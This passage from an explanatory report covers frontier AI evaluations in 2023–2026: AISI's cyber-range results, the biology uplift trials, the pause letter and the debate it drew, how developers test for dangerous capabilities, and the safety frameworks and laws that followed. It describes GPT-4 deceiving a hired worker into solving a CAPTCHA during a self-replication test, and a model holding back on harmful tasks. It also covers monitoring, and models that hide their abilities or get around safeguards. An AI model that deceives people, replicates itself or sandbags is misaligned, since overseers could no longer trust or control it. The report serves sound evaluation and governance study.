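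These networks were easier targets than well-run real ones because nobody was defending them and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access to the network, but the institute cannot say whether it could break into well-defended ones. The first version AISI tested also failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, though it got stuck on the ordinary computers, not the industrial equipment.

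AISI soon received a newer version of Mythos Preview that exceeded these limits, completing The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. A developer can therefore change a model substantially without renaming it, and an evaluation applies only to the version tested.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which appeared the same month, completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, matching the first version of Mythos Preview. It had not completed Cooling Tower by the time of AISI's May article. Because two developers reached this level at about the same time, the skill is less likely to have come from a peculiarity of Anthropic's training. The timing also suggests that other general-purpose models will acquire the skill as they improve.

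Open-weight models took longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on short tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on simulated networks. That put it four to seven months behind the closed models that led before Mythos Preview. The institute warns that this gap can't be used to predict how soon an open model will match the much larger improvement that followed.

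### Could smaller models find the same flaws?

The most prominent criticism came from AISLE, a company that uses several developers' models to find and fix software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, the company's founder, Fort, argues that Anthropic's announcement conflated several different tasks and made all of them seem to require an exceptional model. Fort gave small, cheap models code containing some of the flaws Anthropic had publicized.

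All eight models that Fort tried, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, detected a serious 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, was much harder. One small model worked out the whole problem, while another labeled the code secure.

But Fort had already selected the right piece of code and explained its purpose, while Mythos Preview had to find it among hundreds of files. The security company Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* describes a test in which no model found a flaw when given the entire file containing it. Models came closer when given only the relevant function, but none was reliable. Semgrep argues that models need a precise description of how the flaw works to find it reliably.

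Fort's models also raised many false alarms. After a reader pointed out the problem, Fort gave six of them the corrected FreeBSD code three times each. Only one correctly judged the code safe every time, and three reported a flaw every time. If one function in a thousand has a serious flaw, a model that catches every flaw but wrongly flags half of the safe functions would raise about 500 false alarms for each real flaw. Fort accepts that such a model needs a larger system around it to check the results, and argues that this system matters more than the model.

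A follow-up, AISLE's *System Over Model*, partly answers the objection about selecting the code. It describes a simple program that uses small models to scan a whole codebase without being told where to look. The program repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw and found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. AISLE sells this kind of service, so it stands to benefit from the conclusion, just as Anthropic stands to benefit from making its own model look exceptional.

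The criticism weakens the claim that finding flaws requires a model like Mythos Preview, but it has much less bearing on exploiting them. Fort writes that the experiments do not show that open models can discover and attack this flaw from start to finish, and calls Anthropic's work on exploits its most impressive result. The Decoder likewise reported that two attempts to reproduce Anthropic's findings challenged the model's exclusivity but not its overall performance. The sharpest and least expected improvement was therefore in building exploits, while the ability to find flaws was already more widespread.

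### Flaws in cryptographic software

Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview also found weaknesses in the world's most popular cryptography libraries, the shared code that other programs use for encryption. Some could let an attacker read encrypted messages or forge the certificates that identify websites. The mistakes were in the code rather than the underlying mathematics, so programmers can fix them without replacing the encryption method.

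This was a broader skill than the Firefox test measured. Many of the other flaws make a program misuse its memory, and testing tools can detect that automatically. A program that accepts a forged certificate may run without any visible error. To notice this, a model must compare what the program does with what it is supposed to do, and Carlini and colleagues say such mistakes have historically been much harder to detect with automated tools. Anthropic attributes this ability to the same general improvements. The evidence is thinner, though, because software makers had not yet fixed most of these flaws when the article appeared, and it gave almost no details.

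### Biology improved more gradually

Anthropic had specifically prepared for the possibility that a model could help with biological weapons. Its safety framework describes two levels of danger. At the lower level, a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make known weapons. At the higher level, it could help more expert groups cause a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19. Mythos Preview's biological abilities presumably came from the same general training as its hacking skills, but they improved much less.

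| Measure | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox exploit attempts that succeeded | under 1% | 72% |
| Score on virology questions with images | 48% | 57% |
| Scores on two long virology tasks (out of 1) | 0.79 and 0.91 | 0.81 and 0.94 |
| Critical errors in a virus protocol (out of 18) | 6.6 | 4.3 |

Both models far exceeded the experts' average of 22% on the virology questions, but planning a whole procedure was harder. In the trial in the last row, biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience had up to 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for producing a difficult virus. Twelve worked with Mythos Preview and ten with Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a protocol free of critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

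The groups were so small that the size of the improvement is uncertain. An earlier group using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than the group using the newer Opus 4.6, but the earlier group had four days to do the work instead of three. Writing a protocol also leaves out much of the difficulty, because even experts struggle to carry out this kind of work in a laboratory.

Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to rate how much Mythos Preview could help someone plan a biological or chemical attack, on a scale from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4. The specialists found it good at combining published research, but they also found that it was overconfident and tended to propose overly complicated plans and leave bad assumptions unchallenged. In a separate trial, ten biologists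 used it to plan a biological catastrophe, and graders judged their plans about as good as those made with earlier models.

Anthropic had said in advance that a median of 2 would be a meaningful sign of reaching the lower level. It now says that it is hard to be confident whether the model has reached it, and it applied the corresponding safeguards anyway. It concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached the higher level, mainly because the model was weak at original research. However, on a test of designing biological sequences, the model outscored three-quarters of the 57 specialists who had taken it.

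One plausible reason for the difference between the two fields is that a model can run a program, see it fail and try again within seconds, while a mistake in a biological plan may only show up in the laboratory. This would make it harder for a model to correct its own work in biology, and for a developer to train it to do so.

Gradual progress in biology could still lead to an abrupt change in what people can do. If the 18 possible errors were independent and equally likely, an average of 4.3 errors per protocol would mean that fewer than 1 protocol in 100 had none. At an average of 1.8, about 15 in 100 would have none. Anthropic has said it would consider an average below 1.8 notable.

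## Why did developers and researchers call for caution in 2023, and what did they ask for?

By early 2023, some companies building large language models were warning that they couldn't predict what their next models would do. ChatGPT had been public for only a few months, and OpenAI was about to release GPT-4. Over the rest of the year, academics, campaigners and governments also issued warnings. Most of the warnings cited unpredictable capabilities, but the requests ranged from better testing to a halt in training the largest models.

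### Developers' warnings about their own models

In February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* set out the company's approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". OpenAI admitted it could not predict exactly what would happen and that "most expert predictions have been wrong so far". It planned to release a series of increasingly powerful systems and learn from each one, to avoid having only one chance to get it right.

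OpenAI also said that developers like itself should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. It said they might at some point need independent review before starting to train a system, and that the most advanced developers might have to agree to limit how fast they increased training compute. It wanted public standards for when to stop a training run or withdraw a model, and it thought major governments should know about training runs above a certain size.

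The Astral Codex Ten blog post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared this to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The comparison is fair for the proposals about training and compute, because OpenAI gave no date or trigger for them, but less fair for the proposal about audits, because outside experts had been testing GPT-4 for OpenAI since the previous August.

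In March, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) made emergence more central. Anthropic wrote that large models differ in kind from smaller ones, with differences "including sudden, unpredictable changes". It worried that an advanced system might develop harmful abilities, such as deception or strategic planning, that no smaller system had shown. It also expected the compute used for the largest models to grow about a thousandfold in five years. Compute had grown roughly 250-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3, so Anthropic expected a bigger jump in ability than the one between those two models.

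Anthropic did not think existing systems posed an imminent danger. It said it would soon commit to developing models beyond a certain capability threshold only if it could meet safety standards, and that it would let an independent organization evaluate its models. It argued that researchers could study some dangers only by building large models, but acknowledged that this research might speed up the release of dangerous technology.

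OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March and wrote in its system card that "novel capabilities often emerge in more powerful models." The company was especially concerned about models that could carry out long-term plans or accumulate power and resources. It had asked the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, to test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The versions tested could not, although in one exercise the model got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by pretending to have a vision impairment. The centre could not fine-tune the model and had no access to the final version, which was better in some relevant ways.

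OpenAI urged other developers to make their safety tests open-ended enough to detect unforeseen risks. It also warned that fine-tuning and new ways of prompting could cause a jump in the abilities of a model already in use.

The system card also describes OpenAI's concern that releasing GPT-4 would intensify a race in which companies lowered their safety standards. OpenAI recruited forecasters with good track records to predict how changes to the release would affect signs of such a race. They predicted that either waiting another six months or publicizing the model less would reduce the effect. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work and released GPT-4 without the further delay. The forecast is only weak evidence for delay, because OpenAI called its forecasting methods experimental and did not publish an estimate of how much difference the extra time would make. Still, it shows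 that OpenAI had considered the benefits of waiting before outsiders asked for a pause.

### The letter asking for a pause

Two weeks later, on 28 March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published its letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It described a race to build systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control", and asked developers to step back from "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". The institute also quoted OpenAI's remark that developers might at some point need to limit the growth of compute, and replied that this point had arrived.

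The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers. If they could not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that everyone followed them. The institute also asked for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large concentrations of computing power, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. It did not ask anyone to stop all AI research or withdraw existing products.

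The letter eventually drew 31,810 signatories, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had helped write it. The early list included some false names because the letter leaked before the institute was ready to verify signatures.

The request was also vague. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the Future of Life Institute suggested a limit on training compute, which it called a good proxy for a system's power. But OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's compute, so nobody outside the company could set the limit precisely. Such a limit also would not have prevented gains from better prompting or tools.

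The institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent. Biologists had halted some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and at the conference they agreed on rules for resuming them safely. This suggests that researchers can stop voluntarily and later continue, but it is weaker evidence that companies competing for customers would do the same.

### The objections to the letter

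Several researchers whose work the institute had cited rejected its letter within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) called the letter's language "fearmongering and AI hype". They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" leads people to imagine a sentient being behind the text and to trust what it produces. They said such talk also shifts responsibility away from the companies that build the systems. They asked for laws requiring those companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to answer for their products' outputs.

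AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* criticized the evidence for the letter. The institute had relied on OpenAI's own report to claim that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, but high marks on exams written for people reveal little about how useful a model is at work. The letter also warned of a flood of propaganda, but distributing propaganda had always been harder than writing it, and open models capable of writing it had been available for some time without any prominent campaign using them. The blog post described people's reliance on error-prone tools as more harmful, citing the news site CNET, which found errors in 41 of 77 financial articles it had drafted with an automated tool.

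The critics had a good case about the models of the time. OpenAI's own testers, for example, had found GPT-4 poor at writing exploits. But the institute wanted to pause training of GPT-4's successors, and one model's weaknesses are poor evidence about the next. The institute replied that nobody knew the upper limit of these systems' abilities. Three years later, Mythos Preview could write the kind of exploits that GPT-4 had failed to write. That supports the warning about future models, but it doesn't show that a six-month pause in 2023 would have helped.

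Many critics also objected to the letter's priorities. Gebru and colleagues listed the exploitation of workers, the use of people's data without permission, and the concentration of power in a few companies. Mitchell told Reuters, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." In AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, Sarah Myers West argued that focusing on hypothetical risks distracted from regulation and enforcement that were already needed.

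The Future of Life Institute answered that the two concerns were compatible and that it had supported laws against present harms, including the European Union's AI Act. Although people can care about both, politicians and journalists might still not give both enough attention. The critics claimed that this distraction was happening but did not measure it. Some of their remedies would also have helped with unforeseen capabilities. A rule requiring developers to disclose their training data, for example, would have let outsiders check Anthropic's statement that it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for hacking.

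Critics disagreed about which companies the letter would help. AI Snake Oil thought it helped the leaders by making their products look extraordinarily powerful and giving them an excuse to keep their models secret. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* (spinellis.gr) argued that a limit set at GPT-4 would mainly hold back OpenAI while its competitors caught up. The institute replied that six months was too short for them to catch up. But DeepMind had apparently developed Gopher, which outperformed GPT-3 on many tests, within about seven months of GPT-3's announcement. If rivals were again about seven months behind, a six-month pause could have erased most of OpenAI's lead.

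AI Snake Oil also argued that it would be impractical to contain language models the way governments try to contain nuclear weapons. Models were getting cheaper to build, the knowledge was widespread, and a version of Meta's LLaMA comparable to GPT-3 could run on a 2020 laptop. It argued instead for regulating each application through product-safety and consumer-protection law. The argument against containment is persuasive for abilities that are already widespread, but less so for a model that only one or two companies can build, because for a while those companies can still decide who gets to use it.

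### A one-sentence statement on extinction

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 people had signed it. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and two of the most cited computer scientists, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that Meta's leaders had not signed.

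The statement made no specific request and did not mention unpredictable capabilities. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the statement's preamble said that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that the organizers hoped to open up discussion. The signatures are good evidence that many leading figures took the danger seriously, but the signatories may have disagreed about its causes and what to do about it.

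The objections were similar to those in March. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* pointed to wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and deepfake pornography. *Existential Risk?*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, expressed respect for many of the signatories but called for a conversation about realistic risks. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, agreed that existing harms needed attention but argued that governments should also prepare for dangers that had not yet appeared, which they had failed to do before COVID-19.

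### From a fixed pause to conditions

In May, other researchers, including people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, published a more detailed proposal, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023). They wrote that general-purpose systems tend to display "new and hard-to-forecast capabilities", including harmful ones that their developers never intended. They asked developers to test models for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking and helping to build weapons, and to find out whether a model would be inclined to use them.

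Under this plan, developers would study smaller models for early signs of danger before a large training run. They would then test the new model at regular intervals, and they would delay or pause the run if any results were worrying enough. Shevlane and colleagues advised companies not to promise customers or investors a particular model by a particular date, because such promises would make it harder to stop. They also asked companies to check powerful models carefully before using them internally, and policymakers to require outside audits.

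They acknowledged that tests on smaller models may not predict an emergent ability, and that testers can miss abilities a model already has. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps could greatly improve its performance. Competitors could also rush their work if published test results showed that they were falling behind.

In July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) coined the term "Unexpected Capabilities Problem" in *Frontier AI Regulation* to mean that dangerous abilities "can arise unpredictably and undetected". They also argued that developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a released model, and that the model can spread beyond their control. LLaMA's weights, the trained parameters needed to run it, had appeared on public websites within a week of Meta's announcement. AI Snake Oil had taken this spread as a reason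 not to attempt containment, but Anderljung and colleagues concluded that developers of the most capable models should check them before release, while they could still limit access.

By this time, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had argued that many sudden jumps in ability were effects of how researchers scored the tests. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged the debate but pointed out that researchers had seen jumps in several models, on tasks as different as unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. A strict metric could produce each of these jumps. But much of the argument for regulation did not depend on abilities appearing suddenly, because developers could also miss an ability that grew smoothly, especially if users found new uses for a model or improved it with extra tools and training after release.

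Anderljung and colleagues proposed that governments help create safety standards, require developers to register and report their work on the most advanced models, and give regulators the power to enforce the rules. One option was to require a licence to release such models, and possibly to develop them. Developers would assess the risks before release and let outside experts examine the model. After release, they would repeat a lighter assessment regularly, perhaps every three months. If they found severe risks that they could not reduce with enough confidence, they would keep the model from the public and consider deleting it. Anderljung and colleagues also suggested avoiding large jumps in training compute between models.

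Critics could object that the proposal would protect established companies. Several contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and large companies can more easily afford a licence. Anderljung and colleagues recognized that regulation could stifle innovation and wanted the rules to cover only frontier models. As a starting point, they mentioned a threshold of about 10²⁶ FLOP, perhaps more than anyone had used to train a model at the time. This would have exempted most small developers, but not a new company trying to compete at the frontier.

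Anderljung and colleagues also cited a survey of 51 experts. In it, 98% agreed that leading developers should assess risks and test for dangerous capabilities before release, and about 93% agreed that developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous ones. The sample was small, but a conditional pause was evidently much less controversial among these experts than the six-month pause had been in public.

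In October 2023, Bengio, Hinton and 23 others circulated a paper with further demands. *Science* published a version of it in May 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. In that version, they wrote that unforeseen capabilities "appear spontaneously, without explicit programming" and are often discovered only after release. They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety.

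They also wanted governments to make rules that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities. Until such rules existed, they wanted companies to publish "if-then" commitments to take specified safety measures if they found specified dangerous abilities in their models. They said governments should be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to stop it if necessary. They also said developers should have to show that their plans keep the risks acceptable, as aircraft makers do.

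Conditional rules like these are a good answer to the charge of hype. People who expect slow progress can accept them, because strict requirements take effect only if the dangerous abilities appear. But the rules depend on someone detecting those abilities, and tests can miss them, so Bengio and colleagues ask for large safety margins. They do not specify how large, though the size would largely determine how much the rules slowed development. They also write that choosing between present harms and future risks is "not a question of either/or", because the two often have similar causes and remedies.

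### What governments obtained

On 21 July, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to have people inside and outside their companies test new models before release, to share information about risks, to protect unreleased model weights and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. Many of the commitments covered only models more powerful than those already on the market. The companies faced no specific penalty for breaking their commitments, and the White House did not ask for a pause.

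On 1 November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration at a summit on AI safety in England. The governments said the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm, partly because people did not fully understand the models' capabilities and found them hard to predict. They agreed to identify risks together and to develop their own policies, but set no limits on training or release.

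Bengio and colleagues welcomed governments' early steps but thought those steps fell far short. They objected to relying on companies to report the results of voluntary or loosely specified tests shortly before release. They wanted outside auditors to have full access to a model from the start of development, including the ability to fine-tune it.

### What became of the requests

| Request in 2023 | What followed |
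|---|---|
| A six-month pause in training beyond GPT-4 | None took place |
| An agreed limit on the growth of training compute | Developers reached no such agreement |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities before release | Leading developers made these a normal practice |
| Published commitments tied to capability thresholds | Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024 |
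| Government knowledge of large training runs | A US order of October 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025; the EU's AI Act requires notice above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Licences for frontier models | The United States did not introduce them |
| A third of AI research budgets for safety | No leading developer committed to this |

The letters and papers of 2023 only partly caused the changes that did happen. The Alignment Research Center had tested both GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release, and Anthropic had announced its plan for capability thresholds before the Future of Life Institute published its letter. In November 2023, Britain added a government tester, AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute.

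Developers mostly adopted measures they had proposed themselves, which they could carry out while continuing to train larger models. Requests that would have slowed them down or required large spending on safety mostly failed. This lends some support to critics who thought that talk of extreme risk would do little to constrain the leading companies. But conditional commitments could still slow a developer later if its tests found a dangerous capability and it kept its word.

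In 2025, the Future of Life Institute went beyond the pause it requested in 2023 and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. That statement has about 134,000 signatures, more than four times as many as the 2023 letter.

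## How do developers look for dangerous capabilities before release?

The Alignment Research Center ran the first well-known test of this kind on GPT-4. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, the testers connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. They wanted to know whether this program, given a rented server, a little money and an account with a language-model service, could earn more money, copy itself and become harder to disrupt, all without human help.

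They broke the problem into smaller tasks for the model, such as installing an open-source language model on a new server, making a sensible long-term plan, hiding traces of its activity, deceiving a particular person with a fake message, and hiring people online for simple jobs. The worker who solved a CAPTCHA for GPT-4 was hired as part of that last task. The versions they tested were ineffective at the task as a whole.

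OpenAI called the experiments preliminary. The version it released could read longer inputs than the versions the centre had tested and was better at solving some problems. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require testing that final version with fine-tuning, which the centre had been unable to do. The centre's evaluation team later became METR. Developers now run this kind of test routinely, following several standard steps.

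### How an evaluation works today

Testers begin with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how they would do it and what the AI would contribute. In one of its biological threat models, Anthropic considers people with roughly an undergraduate science degree who want to make a known weapon.

Testers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they choose a task that stands in for the harm. For Mythos Preview, one such task was writing a laboratory protocol for producing a difficult virus. In that trial, none of the biologists avoided all 18 critical errors. They had doctorates, so they were better trained than the people in the threat model. Their failure is more reassuring for that reason, since people with less training would presumably do worse. But testing trained biologists could also hide how much the model would help a beginner.

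The developer then prepares a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, so that nobody mistakes a refusal for inability. Anthropic calls this version "helpful-only". Trials with people take longer than automated tests, so the company ran them on an early helpful-only version of Mythos Preview and used automated tests to check that this version was about as capable as the finished model. It didn't make a direct comparison for Claude Mythos 5, the successor it released to selected partners in June 2026. Anthropic also noticed that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 considered refusing, or held back, on a small share of harmful biology tasks, but the company doesn't think this changed its conclusions.

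For the next step, elicitation, Anthropic gave participants web search and research tools, let the model reason at length, and rewrote the prompts for its automated tests after studying the model's failures. It reports the highest score any version reached. Mistakes still happen at this stage. While testing Mythos Preview's ability to do AI research, Anthropic found a bug that had limited some models to a fifth of the text they could handle at once. It reran the tests on Opus 4.6, and the corrected scores didn't change its earlier decisions.

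A score is hard to interpret without a human baseline. In the virology trial, biologists who had Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the six who had only the internet. Anthropic also had the model write five protocols by itself, which averaged 4.0 critical errors, compared with 4.3 for the people it was helping. The difference is too small to mean much, but the biologists evidently added little to what the model could do alone.

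The choice of baseline can determine a test's result. Anthropic compares what people can do with a model's help to what they could do with the tools of 2023, when language models were much weaker. If it compared each new model only with the one before, a long series of small gains might never look dangerous.

The developer also sets a bar for each test. In the virology trial, the bar was an average below 1.8 critical errors. When specialists rated Mythos Preview's help from 0 to 4, a median of 2 was a sign of the lower biological level. A sign of the higher level would have required at least a third of the specialists, and no fewer than three, to give it a 4. Each bar applies to a single test, while a capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back. The developer weighs all the tests together to decide whether a model has crossed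 a threshold.

Finally, the developer leaves a safety margin in case the tests missed something. It can set the threshold below the level that would be dangerous, or add safeguards whenever it can't rule the danger out. Anthropic was unsure whether Mythos Preview had reached the lower biological level, so it applied safeguards as if the model had.

Nobody has a good way to calculate how large the margin should be. In the virology trial, the average number of critical errors would have to fall by more than half to reach the bar, and even someone with a perfect protocol would still have to do the difficult laboratory work. But no one knows how to convert a number of critical errors into a probability of catastrophe, so it is unclear whether that margin is large enough.

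### A close call in biology

Anthropic's judgement was harder for Mythos 5. Anthropic's higher biological threshold covers new weapons, and a model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. To test this without asking anyone to plan an attack, Anthropic gave each of six pairs 16 hours to work on protecting rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Each pair consisted of a biologist with a doctorate and an expert in using language models. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists.

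Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Independent graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic calls this exercise the strongest evidence from any single test that the model might be over the threshold.

With only six teams, however, generalists would take both of the top two places one time in five (3/6 × 2/5) even if the kind of biologist made no difference. The result suggests that the specialists had no large advantage, which is closer to what the threshold is about, but it doesn't show that generalists with the model are better than specialists with it. All six teams used Mythos 5, so the exercise also doesn't show how far apart they would have been without it.

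Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It pointed to the model's lack of original ideas and its tendency to carry out plans even after noticing flaws in them. It also admitted that it could not check in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work. The public version has extra filters that block advanced biology.

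In April 2026, the threshold still covered any model able to "significantly help" a capable group create weapons that could do far more harm than past catastrophes. Anthropic acknowledged that, read literally, this already described Mythos Preview and many other models, because they make biologists more productive in general. In May, two weeks before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic rewrote the threshold to focus on whether a model could replace scarce experts. The new wording is more precise, and there were good reasons to change the old one. But Anthropic writes the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether its model has passed, so outsiders have to trust that the timing didn't matter.

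### What the safety frameworks require

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties capability thresholds to safeguards and decisions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have one. The frameworks of the three leading American developers differ in what they cover and how firmly they commit the company.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
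|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4 (July 2026) | 2 (April 2025) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Dangers with thresholds | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; loss of control |
| What crossing a threshold triggers | Safeguards, security measures and a published assessment of the risk | Safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development at the "Critical" level | A review of the evidence for safety before release and, for AI research, before large-scale internal use |
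| Dangers not on the list | The company may hold back a model at its own discretion | "Research categories" for dangers it can't yet measure well | A general process for identifying risks |

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treats automated research as dangerous if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of progress, so that two years of progress happen in one. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the pace, the gain in one year would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

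The policy is less strict about what happens next. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Version 3, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

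This argument has some force, because the danger depends on what every developer does. But each leading company can say the same about its rivals, and if they all accept the argument, none will pause first. Anthropic has therefore added some commitments that depend on its competitors, meant to keep it in line with its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. Under one of these, if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model over the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is under control. A company in a close race will seldom have clear evidence of such a lead.

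OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels for each danger it tracks. A model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems from a general instruction. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objected that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to a model at that level.

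In August 2026, while testing a model called Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day. OpenAI tightened its security, began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training, and paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. It still released the model as GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks later, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the model had reached the Critical level.

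The lists of dangers also depend on each company's judgement, even when companies are looking at much the same technology. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI would no longer specifically evaluate how persuasive its models were, although recent ones had reached "medium" risk on that measure. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025).

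Google DeepMind's framework has the most explicit safety margin of the three. In April 2026, DeepMind added "tracked" levels, which are meant to reveal less extreme risks before a model reaches a critical level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the change, says that reaching a tracked level triggers an assessment and safeguards in proportion to the risk.

### Dangers that are not on the list

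All three frameworks leave some room for unexpected dangers, but none gives much detail on how to find them. In its first framework, in 2023, OpenAI promised to keep searching for "unknown-unknowns", kinds of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified. The 2025 version has research categories instead. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, these include models that copy themselves, hide their abilities or get around safety mechanisms. OpenAI therefore now studies the danger of self-replication, the subject of the GPT-4 test, without a threshold that would trigger safeguards.

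OpenAI fully tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the company can measure it. The measurement requirement is sensible for a rule that has to produce clear decisions, but an unforeseen capability will usually fail it at first because nobody has built a test for that capability.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* makes identifying risks the first stage. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months and has to explain in them how it chose the threats it assesses. Its policy also says that its commitments about competitors don't prevent it from holding back a model for other reasons, and that it would "strongly consider" a pause in such cases. The company is therefore free to react to a surprise but not required to.

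### What the laws add

GovAI notes that frameworks like these became a foundation for regulation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

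From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is small for a company of that size.

The European Union's code of practice, published in 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the safety rules in the AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other serious risks and, in most cases, bring in independent evaluators. The list appears to have influenced what companies test, or at least matches it. Anthropic gave outside groups access to Mythos Preview for tests in the same four areas, even though its own policy has no threshold for cyberattacks or manipulation.

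California and the EU mostly leave developers to choose their own thresholds. A law that holds a company to its published framework makes it harder to abandon a promise quietly, but also gives the company a reason to promise less.

### When a test stops being useful

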